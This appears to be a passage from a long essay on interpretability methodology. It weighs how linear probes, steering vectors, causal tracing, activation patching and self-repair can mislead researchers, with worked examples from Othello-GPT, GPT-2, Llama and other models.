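Li and colleagues' core claim was that the network keeps track of the board. They trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and the lowest error rate was 20.4%. The best linear probe on an untrained network had an error rate of 26.7%, so training the network had apparently made little difference. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network, but no lower than 25.4% on an untrained one.

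Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used this information. They adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on that board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. They concluded that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way". The rescue was careful because it included a causal test and a control that could have failed. The core claim has held up, but the conclusion about nonlinearity has not.

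In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy. With the black and white labels, linear probes reached 75.0% and nonlinear probes 98.7%.

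The colour labels had failed because a disc's colour depends on the product of two signs. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when m × t = +1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, and no weighted sum of two independent signs correlates with their product. So a linear probe trained on colour should detect whether a square is occupied but do little better than guess the colour. About 47% of squares are occupied, so guessing would give an error rate of around 23.5%, close to the 20.4% and 25.0% that the two teams measured.

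The nonlinear probes had succeeded by doing the multiplication themselves, which is the problem Hewitt and Liang had warned about. The untrained network used as a control did not reveal this, because it had not computed whose disc was whose either.

The new explanation also made a prediction that the old one did not. If the network stores "mine" and "yours" as directions, then simply adding a vector should change what it treats as the board. Nanda and colleagues added vectors at each layer and counted errors in the predicted moves:

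| Intervention | Errors after flipping a disc | Errors after erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Edits guided by the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a linear direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The vectors worked at least as well as the more complicated edits. In Lakatos's terms, this change was progressive. It also had independent support, because some attention heads in the network attended only to one player's moves.

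Later work has mostly agreed. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that, with the new labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the later ones. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used different methods and also found evidence that language models learn the board. But the board may not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board.

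The case shows why it is risky to infer nonlinearity from a failed linear probe, since the network may encode a closely related property linearly. "Linear" is also a less definite limit than it seems, because whether an encoding is linear depends on which property is being considered. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a unit whose value is the square of a distance. That unit encodes distance nonlinearly but distance squared linearly. If researchers may try any number of new labels after a failure, they have the same problem as with the 1,800 steering settings, and they need to confirm the chosen label on a new test, as researchers did in the vector experiment.

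### Onions and circles

Some networks do use codes that no relabelling of this kind would make linear. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. They found "onion" representations, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes as plainly nonlinear.

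An onion code works roughly like decimal places. The number 4.72 stores the digits 4, 7 and 2 at different scales, and reading the 7 requires removing the 4 first. No single direction corresponds to the second digit, because all the digits lie along the same line. Onion codes make the nonlinearity explanation a real possibility for small recurrent networks, but they don't show that a large transformer stores urgency the same way.

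In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found, for example, that pretrained language models represent the days of the week on a circle. The circle lies in a plane, so it fits the linear representation hypothesis as defined earlier, which allows features to occupy linear subspaces, although people often cite it as a nonlinear encoding.

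The circular arrangement can still make a steering vector fail. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at about (0.62, 0.78). The difference between them, (−0.38, 0.78), moves Monday to Tuesday. Friday is at about (−0.90, −0.43), and adding the same vector moves it to (−1.28, 0.35). That point lies outside the circle and is nearest to Thursday, so the vector that moves Monday one day later moves Friday roughly one day earlier.

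A linear probe would have no trouble here, because each day's point has the largest dot product with its own direction. Patching both dimensions of the plane from another run would also work. So when a probe succeeds and a single steering vector fails, the reason may be that the feature needs two dimensions, and researchers can test this without giving up linear methods. (Steering along curved paths, discussed later, is another option.)

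It is less clear whether large language models use any truly nonlinear codes. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, nobody had found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model by August 2025. In November 2026, *Parasite Features* cited nine papers, three of them from that year, as growing evidence that networks' representations may go beyond the linear hypothesis. But the nine include Engels and colleagues' work on circles and Csordás and colleagues' work on small recurrent networks, so there is less evidence about large models than the number of papers suggests.

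### Inferring nonlinearity from unreliable steering

The Othello researchers looked for a nonlinear code and tried to manipulate it. In a study of 36 behaviours, posted in February 2026, Braun infers nonlinearity more indirectly, from how steering vectors fail. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model, on two-choice questions about its behaviour and personality. As noted earlier, steering was more reliable when the paired differences agreed. It was also more reliable when the two groups of examples overlapped less along the steering direction. Braun takes this as a sign that the model often encodes the behaviours nonlinearly.

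Braun also found that vectors built from seven types of prompt pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that the failures come from the behaviours themselves rather than from one badly made vector.

But a single direction can be inadequate even when every encoding is linear. Suppose a dataset mixes two kinds of question. The model relies on direction v₁ for 80% of them and on v₂ for the rest. Both directions have length 1, and they are 120 degrees apart. The difference of means is then 0.8v₁ + 0.2v₂. Adding it raises the reading along v₁ by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, but changes the reading along v₂ by 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so steering has the opposite of the intended effect on 20% of the questions. The differences between pairs also point in two directions, so they would show the low agreement that Braun associates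 with unreliable steering.

A more basic alternative is that the model has no feature for the behaviour. A questionnaire about a personality trait may group together answers that the model produces for unrelated reasons. In that case too, the differences would scatter and the groups would overlap. Braun's measurements can help predict which vectors will be unreliable, but they don't distinguish a nonlinear feature from several linear ones or from none.

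Researchers could separate these possibilities by steering the least reliable behaviours in two new ways, fixing the size of both methods in advance. One would choose among a few fixed directions depending on the question, and the other would apply a nonlinear edit. If Braun is right, the nonlinear edit should do better on new questions, and its advantage should be largest where the differences agree least. If the fixed directions do just as well, the behaviours are probably mixtures. If neither method beats random edits of the same size, the model is more likely to lack such a feature.

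## Experiments on the wrong-layer explanation

When steering for urgency fails at layer 15, researchers often say that they intervened at the wrong layer (A1) or that later layers cancelled the change (A5). These explanations should be easier to check than nonlinearity, because a model has only a few dozen layers, but there is no limit to the possible nonlinear codes. However, researchers need a way to tell which layer is right before they can say that one was wrong, and one well-known method for choosing a layer turned out to be unreliable.

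### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they ran the model three times:

1. They ran it normally and saved every activation.
2. They added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer, "Seattle".
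3. They kept the noise but restored one of the saved activations.

The tracing effect of an activation is how much restoring it raises the probability of the right answer. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the layer-15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. The MLPs had a much larger effect than attention at that token, and Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

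They then edited those MLPs with ROME, a method that changes the weights of a single MLP so that the model gives a new answer, such as "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is. The edits carried over to reworded prompts best when made in roughly the layers identified by tracing, which seemed to confirm the tracing results.

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made it fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completes correctly, and edited each one at nine different layers. They measured success with a rewrite score,

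(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, facts should be easier to rewrite at layers where their tracing effects are large. They were not. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

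These figures are a slightly unfair test of tracing, because the average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left very little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2%.

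The result may not refute Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If the conjecture is right, edits should work throughout the middle layers whatever tracing shows for a particular fact, and they did. Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where information passes during a normal run, while editing shows where a change best alters the output. Anyone who accepts this defence can no longer cite a successful edit as confirmation of a tracing result.

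Replying in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues agreed that tracing is a poor guide to editing but argued that location still matters. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport at each layer, and treated the layers where accuracy rose fastest as the ones where the model looks up the fact. Then they fine-tuned three models to give the wrong sport for some athletes, changing either the lookup layers or components chosen in other ways.

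The edits to the lookup layers were more thorough. They carried over to multiple-choice questions, a format the researchers had not used in the edits, and outperformed edits to other locations on those questions by more than 40%. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes. This recovered up to 63% of the facts about the other half when the edits had followed causal tracing, but only about 20% when they had targeted the lookup layers.

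This was a good rescue of the idea that location matters, because the edits could have failed either test. However, the retraining result comes from a single task; in the others, the facts came back too easily or not at all, regardless of where the edits were made. The study also shows that researchers cannot always check the layer (A1) separately from the output measure (A6), because an edit can look successful on the original prompt but fail on a multiple-choice question.

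### What a successful edit shows about a location

Researchers who blame a failed test on the choice of layer usually try other layers, and may take success at one as proof that they have found the feature. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* using Alpaca-7B, whose attention layers are made up of 1,024 heads in total. An earlier method for making models more truthful trains a probe on each head, picks the 16 heads with the best probes and adds a difference-of-means vector to each of them.

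With those vectors, steering at the 16 chosen heads worked far better than steering at random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect. This suggests that the chosen heads are where the model represents truth.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the vectors with edits trained to favour true answers over false ones. A trained edit at the chosen heads worked about as well as one spread over every head in the model, but edits at the same random heads that had looked useless before often worked just as well. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of these edits matched the whole-model edit, although none of the heads had high probe accuracy. If that sample is representative, editing any one of about 200 of the 1,024 heads would work as well as editing them all.

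So the first experiment failed at the random heads because the vectors were poor, and a researcher who blamed the location would have been wrong.

One objection is that a trained edit can install a behaviour instead of drawing on something the head already does. The flexible maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments similarly carried out part of the algorithm themselves. This is reasonable, but it supports the main conclusion. If an edit can install a behaviour almost anywhere, its success at a location doesn't show that the model kept the relevant information there.

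Wang and Veitch studied only one behaviour in one model, but a single counterexample can refute a general inference. They ask researchers to state precisely what they mean by saying that a behaviour has a location. The claim could mean only that some edit there changes the behaviour, which is easy to satisfy. It could also mean that the behaviour depends on that location, in which case removing it should damage the behaviour. However, removal tests can also mislead if other parts of the network compensate.

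### How much later layers compensate

To measure compensation, researchers compare two quantities. A component's direct effect is what it adds, by itself, to the logit of the correct next token (the token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities). The total effect of removing the component also includes everything that later layers do differently as a result. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

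self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect.

In their example, an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit. When they replace its output with the one it produces on an unrelated text, that contribution disappears, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the lost contribution.

McGrath and colleagues found compensation of about this size when they removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model. For middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At some depths, the size of the direct effect also predicted the compensation well, explaining 92% of its variance at layer 23 of 32.

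Rushing and Nanda found a much messier pattern when they removed single heads and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. Later parts of the network partly compensated for the loss of many heads, but the amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the model predicted the next token better without the head.

Part of the compensation is just arithmetic. Before applying its output map, the model divides the final activation by a number S, which is proportional to the activation's length once the model has centred it. Removing a head usually shortens the activation, so the divisor falls to a smaller value, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. The logit then changes by

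(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% difference in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no later component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate the share due to rescaling at around 30%, but they describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of self-repair.

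Other compensation comes from components that normally counteract the one removed, like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied a task in which the model must name the right person. After the researchers removed the three heads that copy the name to the output, two such opposing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the self-repair, but that different prompts involve different neurons. A researcher therefore can't prevent it by switching off the same neurons in every test.

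The claim that later layers compensated for a steering vector makes several predictions that researchers can check:

- Later components should change their contributions in the opposite direction to the vector's effect, by nearly enough to cancel it.
- Holding those components at their usual values should bring the effect back.
- A larger sample should usually reveal a small remaining effect, because compensation is rarely complete.

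In the second check, researchers should freeze only the suspected components. A steering vector may need other later layers to have any effect, and freezing everything would block their contribution too.

The third prediction makes compensation a weak explanation for a complete null result. If later layers cancel 70% of an effect, 30% remains, and a test that can detect a quarter of the original effect should still find it. But these measurements come from removing components and looking at next-token predictions. The same percentages may not apply to adding a vector, or to the verdict in a long reply, which a small change in logits might not alter.

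### When either of two causes is enough

Compensation is one case of a wider problem that Mueller (2024) describes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. In one example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so it still breaks if one is taken away. Someone who tested the rocks one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

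A network can behave the same way. Suppose a unit's value is A₁ + A₂ but can't exceed 1, and both inputs are 1. The value stays at 1 unless both inputs are removed, which brings it to 0. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller classes self-repair as a related case, preemption, in which the second cause acts only if the first is absent. For example, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if hers hadn't.

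Removing components in pairs would expose two redundant causes, but Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs. Mueller recommends a cheaper addition to the usual test, which is to switch a component on where it is normally inactive as well as removing it where it is active. The results depend on how the output combines its causes:

| What the output needs | Remove one cause when all are active | Switch one on when all are inactive |
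|---|---|---|
| Either of two causes | No change | Output changes |
| Both of two causes | Output changes | No change |
| Any two of three causes | No change | No change |
| None of these causes | No change | No change |

Redundancy can therefore explain why removing the signal failed, but not why adding it failed to steer non-urgent cases towards urgency. If the signal were enough at either of two locations, adding it at one of them should have worked. To explain the failed steering, a defender of the claim would have to say that the model needs the signal at several locations at once. Steering at two locations together would test this and would also distinguish between the last two rows of the table.

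Researchers have documented preemption in language models, but Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When an output has several causes, their effects usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference by itself. A researcher who appeals to overdetermination therefore needs to identify the second cause.

### Predicting the layer before steering

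The wrong-layer explanation is much stronger if researchers can name the right layer before they steer. The diagnostic measure from the London-to-Paris experiment, which Billa proposed in April 2026, is meant to do this. A layer's score, A_lin, is the accuracy of the model's own output map when researchers apply it directly to that layer's activation, and computing it requires no training. Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to correct the activation before applying the map, and used its accuracy, A_mlp, to check whether the layer contained the information in some other form. The two scores define three regimes:

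| A_mlp | A_lin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The concept is not in this layer yet, and no steering method can work |
| High | Low | A difference of means will fail, but a nonlinear method might work |
| High | High | A difference of means will work |

To test whether the score predicts which concepts researchers can steer, Billa built families of prompts with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and steered towards one of them. Across the 23 or 24 families testable in each of five models, the rank correlation between a family's highest score and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. In Gemma-2-2B, the continent family's highest score was 0.41, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 20 percentage points. The family for "ancient" and "modern" scored zero, and steering had no effect.

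The London-to-Paris demonstration compared layers within a model. In Gemma-2-2B, the score was zero at layer 13, the middle layer where steering failed. It peaked at 0.20 at layer 22, where the steered model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering failed at layer 8 and worked at layer 13.

These results show that a poor choice of layer can produce a null result even when the same method works at another layer of the same model. They don't completely isolate the effect of the layer, because Billa computed a new vector at each layer, so the vector's direction and length changed too. They also don't show that the choice of layer caused any other test to fail.

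The middle layer was also a weak baseline. In Gemma-2-2B, always steering at the next-to-last layer gave the same effect as choosing the layer by its score for three of five concept families, and 92% and 79% of the effect for the other two. The score and the steering effect both tend to rise towards the end of the network, although they still had a correlation of 0.51 after Billa controlled for depth.

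For geography, one of the five families, whether the score is highest at the best layer for steering depends on whether the final layer is included. The score is highest at the final layer, where steering had only 0.1% of the best effect. In a second comparison, Billa excludes the final layer as anomalous, and the score is then highest at the layer where steering worked best. A correction for mismatched scaling removed the final-layer anomaly in two other models but not in Gemma, so the reason for the exclusion is weakest in the model where it changes the result.

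Trained probes were worse than the score at identifying which layer to steer. In all five families, a probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.4 percentage points, while steering at the most effective layer raised it by 35.

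Success at a late layer shows that the direction affects the output, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the direction to work out the answer. The score is high where the activation has almost been converted into the next word, so adding a "Paris" vector there may just make the model more likely to write "Paris". One steered completion of "The capital of England is" included the words "the capital of France is Paris", which suggests that the vector had added a word to the answer without changing what the model represented about England.

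The boldest prediction is that no method can work in the first regime, but Billa tested only differences of means. Wang and Veitch's trained edits worked at heads where probes gave unremarkable results, which suggests the prediction is too strong, although their study used a different model and behaviour. A direct test would train an edit at a layer where both scores are near zero. If such edits kept failing, researchers would have a principled reason to stop trying new methods there.

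### A first comparison that failed

Billa's first comparison between concepts did not support the score. Across a mix of families, including arithmetic, geography and word sequences, the correlation between score and steering effect was only 0.18 (p = 0.54). Billa attributed the weak correlation to differences in the number of possible answers, the number of examples and the prompt format, and built the two-answer families to remove those differences.

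By Lakatos's conditions, the rescue was progressive. It predicted that the correlation would appear in matched families, which could have been false but held in five models. Scores from one model also predicted steering in others. For instance, scores from Qwen-1.5B had a correlation of 0.85 with steering effects in Llama-8B. Billa also reported the failed comparison, so readers can judge the rescue for themselves.

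It is less certain that the differences blamed for the first failure actually caused it. In Gemma-2-2B, all the mixed families had peak scores of at least 0.28, while just over half of the new families scored below 0.1 and barely responded to steering. Adding many concepts that barely respond would raise the correlation even if the other differences did not matter.

When Billa kept only families that scored above 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B (12 families) and 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B (9 families), and neither figure is statistically significant. The correlation was at least 0.84 in the other three models, so in those models the score does more than separate the concepts that respond from those that don't. Someone could test the explanation directly by putting the differences back, for example by giving some of the matched families ten possible answers, and seeing whether the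 correlation disappears. Billa does not report such a test.

Another limitation of the score for urgency is that every correct answer in the main experiments was a single token, whereas a model can recommend emergency care in many ways, most of them several words long. Billa suggests scoring the first token or adding up the probabilities of all suitable tokens, but has not tested either systematically.

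A demonstration on refusal, which also involves longer replies, used a different measure: how well a direction separated harmful prompts from harmless ones at each layer. This measure correlated with steering success at 0.945, but over only eight layers of one small model. It is also close to probe accuracy, which was a poor guide for the other concepts. For now, researchers who blame the layer for a failed urgency test will probably have to search the other layers and confirm any success on new cases.

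## Measurements of altered activations and the off-distribution explanation

If researchers steer for urgency at every layer and still find no effect, they can argue that their edits produced activations the network never produces on ordinary input, so its response to them is uninformative. In doing so, they reject A4, the premise that later layers can process the altered activations. They can check part of this explanation directly by measuring how far the altered activations lie from natural ones, but a large distance doesn't show that the distance caused the failure.

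### How interventions leave the natural range

Grant and colleagues proved that a patch can produce an unnatural activation even when both of the activations it combines are natural. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one activation lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r), so both are on the edge. A patch that takes the horizontal coordinate from one and the vertical coordinate from the other gives (r, r), which lies at a distance of

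√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r.

Each coordinate is an ordinary value, but no ordinary input produces the two together.

The proof shows only that some swaps leave the disc. If natural activations were spread evenly over the disc, about 9.5% of random swaps would land outside it. Grant and colleagues also prove more generally that swapping coordinates between any two natural activations always produces a natural activation only if every combination of natural coordinate values is itself natural. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet that condition.

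They then measured how three methods alter activations in language models. In mean-difference patching, they added the average difference between two conditions to activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For SAEs, they replaced activations of the same model with the SAE reconstructions. The third method was distributed alignment search, which patches through a trained rotation of the kind Sutter's team tested. They compared natural and altered activations by earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the baseline distance between two sets of natural activations.

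The SAE result is relevant to the triage study, which also replaced activations with reconstructions. Grant and colleagues had not changed any feature, so the reconstruction alone shifted the activations. They add that divergence doesn't make a method invalid or its conclusions wrong.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Whether divergence matters depends on what later layers do with it. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to h does not affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless. They also call harmless any other change that leaves the output of the remaining layers the same, such as a change in a number's magnitude when later layers use only its sign.

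Divergence is pernicious if it activates pathways that are inactive on natural input. Their example is a small network with three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is high enough. The network classifies an input as A if the sum of the three outputs is positive. On natural class-A inputs, either unit 1 or unit 2 is active, and unit 3 never is. Adding the mean difference vector between the classes makes the network classify both of the example's class-B inputs as A, and for one of them the new classification comes entirely from unit 3. A researcher who looked only at the classifications would think the vector had worked in the normal way.

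Grant and colleagues say that the vector changes the verdict only through this hidden pathway, but by their own numbers this is false for the other input, where the verdict changes through unit 1. That unit takes the value 0.25, as it does on a natural class-A input. They also move the altered activations to the nearest point between the natural class-A activations, find that the effect disappears, and treat this as confirmation. However, the effect disappears for both inputs. The nearest point is the average of two class-A activations, and the network does not classify that average as class A. So forcing activations back towards natural ones can create a failure as well as expose a false success.

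Some pernicious changes show up only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a patched activation still gives class A while a separate context signal is weak. When the signal is between 0.75 and 1, the same patch gives a third class, C, which a signal of that size would never produce alone. Testing every context is impossible in practice, so Grant and colleagues recommend at least checking whether an intervention's effect depends on context.

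They also tried to reduce divergence during training. For each patched activation, they averaged natural activations that had the variable values the patch was supposed to produce, then added a penalty for differing from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on this penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%.

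The penalty also helped when Grant and colleagues trained the map on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 training runs, divergence explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. The runs used three training methods, so some of that correlation may come from other differences between the methods. Grant and colleagues warn that a hidden pathway may remain even after divergence is reduced, and they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless.

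### Why the explanation also applies to successes

If the network's response to altered activations really means nothing, a null result must be equally likely whether the core claim, C, is true or false:

P(null | C) = P(null | not C).

A test either shows the predicted effect or does not, so the probability of an effect is one minus the probability of a null result. It follows that

P(effect | C) = P(effect | not C).

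Researchers who dismiss a failed test because the altered activations were too unnatural must also dismiss successes obtained with the same method at the same strength, unless they can show that the activations in the successful tests were closer to normal.

The off-distribution explanation can cast doubt on successful results too. Suppose someone defended the claim about hazards in the triage study by saying that a vector of strength 10 had pushed Qwen too far from its normal activations. A vector four times as strong corrected most of the same model's hallucinated web actions. The two strength scales may not match, so the defender could be right. But they would have to measure how far each vector pushed the model from its normal activations, and if the web vector pushed it further, they would have to doubt the web result as well.

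A defender might make the weaker claim that unnatural activations often hide a real effect but seldom produce a false one. Suppose C starts with a probability of 0.7, and steering produces the predicted effect 30% of the time if C is true and 2% of the time if it is false. A failure then lowers the probability of C only to 0.62, while a success raises it to 0.97, so a success is much stronger evidence, as the defender would like. But if unnatural activations produce the effect 20% of the time when C is false, a success raises the probability only to 0.78.

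The rate of imitation is therefore crucial, and researchers can estimate it by moving activations equally far in random directions. The rate is probably low when the predicted effect is specific, since random damage will rarely make a model recommend an ambulance in a sensible sentence. It may be much higher when researchers train the intervention to produce the effect, because training can produce it through any pathway that works, including one the network never otherwise uses. This could explain why trained edits at randomly chosen heads changed Alpaca's truthfulness.

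The off-distribution explanation also fits some failures better than others. If later layers can't process an activation, their output should usually be disrupted. In the triage study, clamping SAE features changed no verdicts, which would be surprising if the activations had been badly distorted. The explanation fits the attempt to correct Llama's medical errors better, because steering changed many answers without reliably improving them.

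### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how a patch can succeed through a pathway the network does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input, x. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x.

Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. Unit 2 would affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Unit 3 varies with the input and determines the output.

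Suppose researchers patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. Patching unit 3 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. They could instead patch along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along that direction, so the patch adds (4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch also fully reproduces the output of the input-5 run, although neither of the units it changes affects the output in normal operation. The runs differ along this direction only because of unit 1, but patching along it also changes unit 2.

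Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The task, which Sutter's team later gave to Pythia models, was to name the recipient when one of two named people gives something to the other. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the two names, in the MLP at layer 8 and in the residual stream just after it. They measured how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong name in the model's scores. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name scored higher on average.

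| What they patched | MLP at layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the researchers removed the part that the layer's output weights ignore, whereas the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. They concluded that the MLP direction worked largely through a dormant pathway. They think such directions are common, because this MLP's output weights ignore at least three quarters of its dimensions. They also show that a patch along a single direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the model's weights. This may explain why Hase's team could edit facts at layers where causal tracing had found little effect.

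In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They argued that distributed representations normally include parts that the next weights ignore, and that a method should be able to find such representations. They also applied the check to unit 3 of the copying network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Without its disconnected part, the patch changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, keeping 20% of its effect, so this direction would count as an illusion by the same check.

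The 20% depends on whether one rescales what is left of the direction. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues did not scale the remainder back to length 1. They say that rescaling would make the drop larger, but in this network it eliminates the drop, and the output becomes 5. The misleading direction also keeps its full effect with rescaling, and it keeps 40% without it. So in the copying network, the check still either treats the two directions alike or favours the wrong one.

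Distance from natural activations also fails to identify the misleading patch. Natural hidden values have the form (x, 0, x). The genuine patch produces (1, 0, 5), about 2.8 from the nearest natural activation, while the misleading patch produces (3, 2, 1), about 2.4 away. The genuine patch is farther away even though it differs from (5, 0, 5), the natural activation for an input of 5, only in unit 1, which has no effect.

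Part of the disagreement is about which claim a patch tests. Both patches show that the hidden layer can control the output, but only the patch to unit 3 shows how the network normally copies its input. Makelov and colleagues accept that this distinction is somewhat artificial in the copying network, because rotating the coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions. But they argue that a similar change of coordinates in a transformer would have to mix separate components, such as the MLP and the residual stream.

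The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect in GPT-2. The MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component is important if patching it removes nearly half of the model's preference, even if the answer rarely changes.

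The most informative result may be that patching the whole MLP activation did not shift the preference towards the wrong name at all. Any information the layer contains about name order therefore seems to have a negligible net effect on the answer. The layer could still contain two signals that normally cancel, and the trained direction would then have isolated one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair, but they do not rule it out.

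### Steering along natural activations

One way to test the off-distribution explanation is to steer while keeping activations in their natural range. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this with ordered concepts such as the days of the week. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer-28 activations separately for each correct answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through these averages, and for the days of the week this curve forms a loop.

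To steer from Tuesday to Friday, they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a path between the two averages. In manifold steering, the path followed the curve, passing close to Wednesday and Thursday. In linear steering, the path was a straight line. They repeated this for 16 prompts and measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces naturally. Lower values in this table are closer to natural:

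| Concept | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the straight lines strayed 2.8 times as far. Probability moved smoothly from one day to the next along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that are not adjacent, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. Similarly, in a small network trained to predict video of a car in a valley, steering the network's estimate of the car's position in a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars partway along.

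Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.47 to 0.78 for the four concepts, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for the straight line. However, they searched only within a 32-dimensional part of the space in which they had fitted the curve, so activations elsewhere might produce the same outputs.

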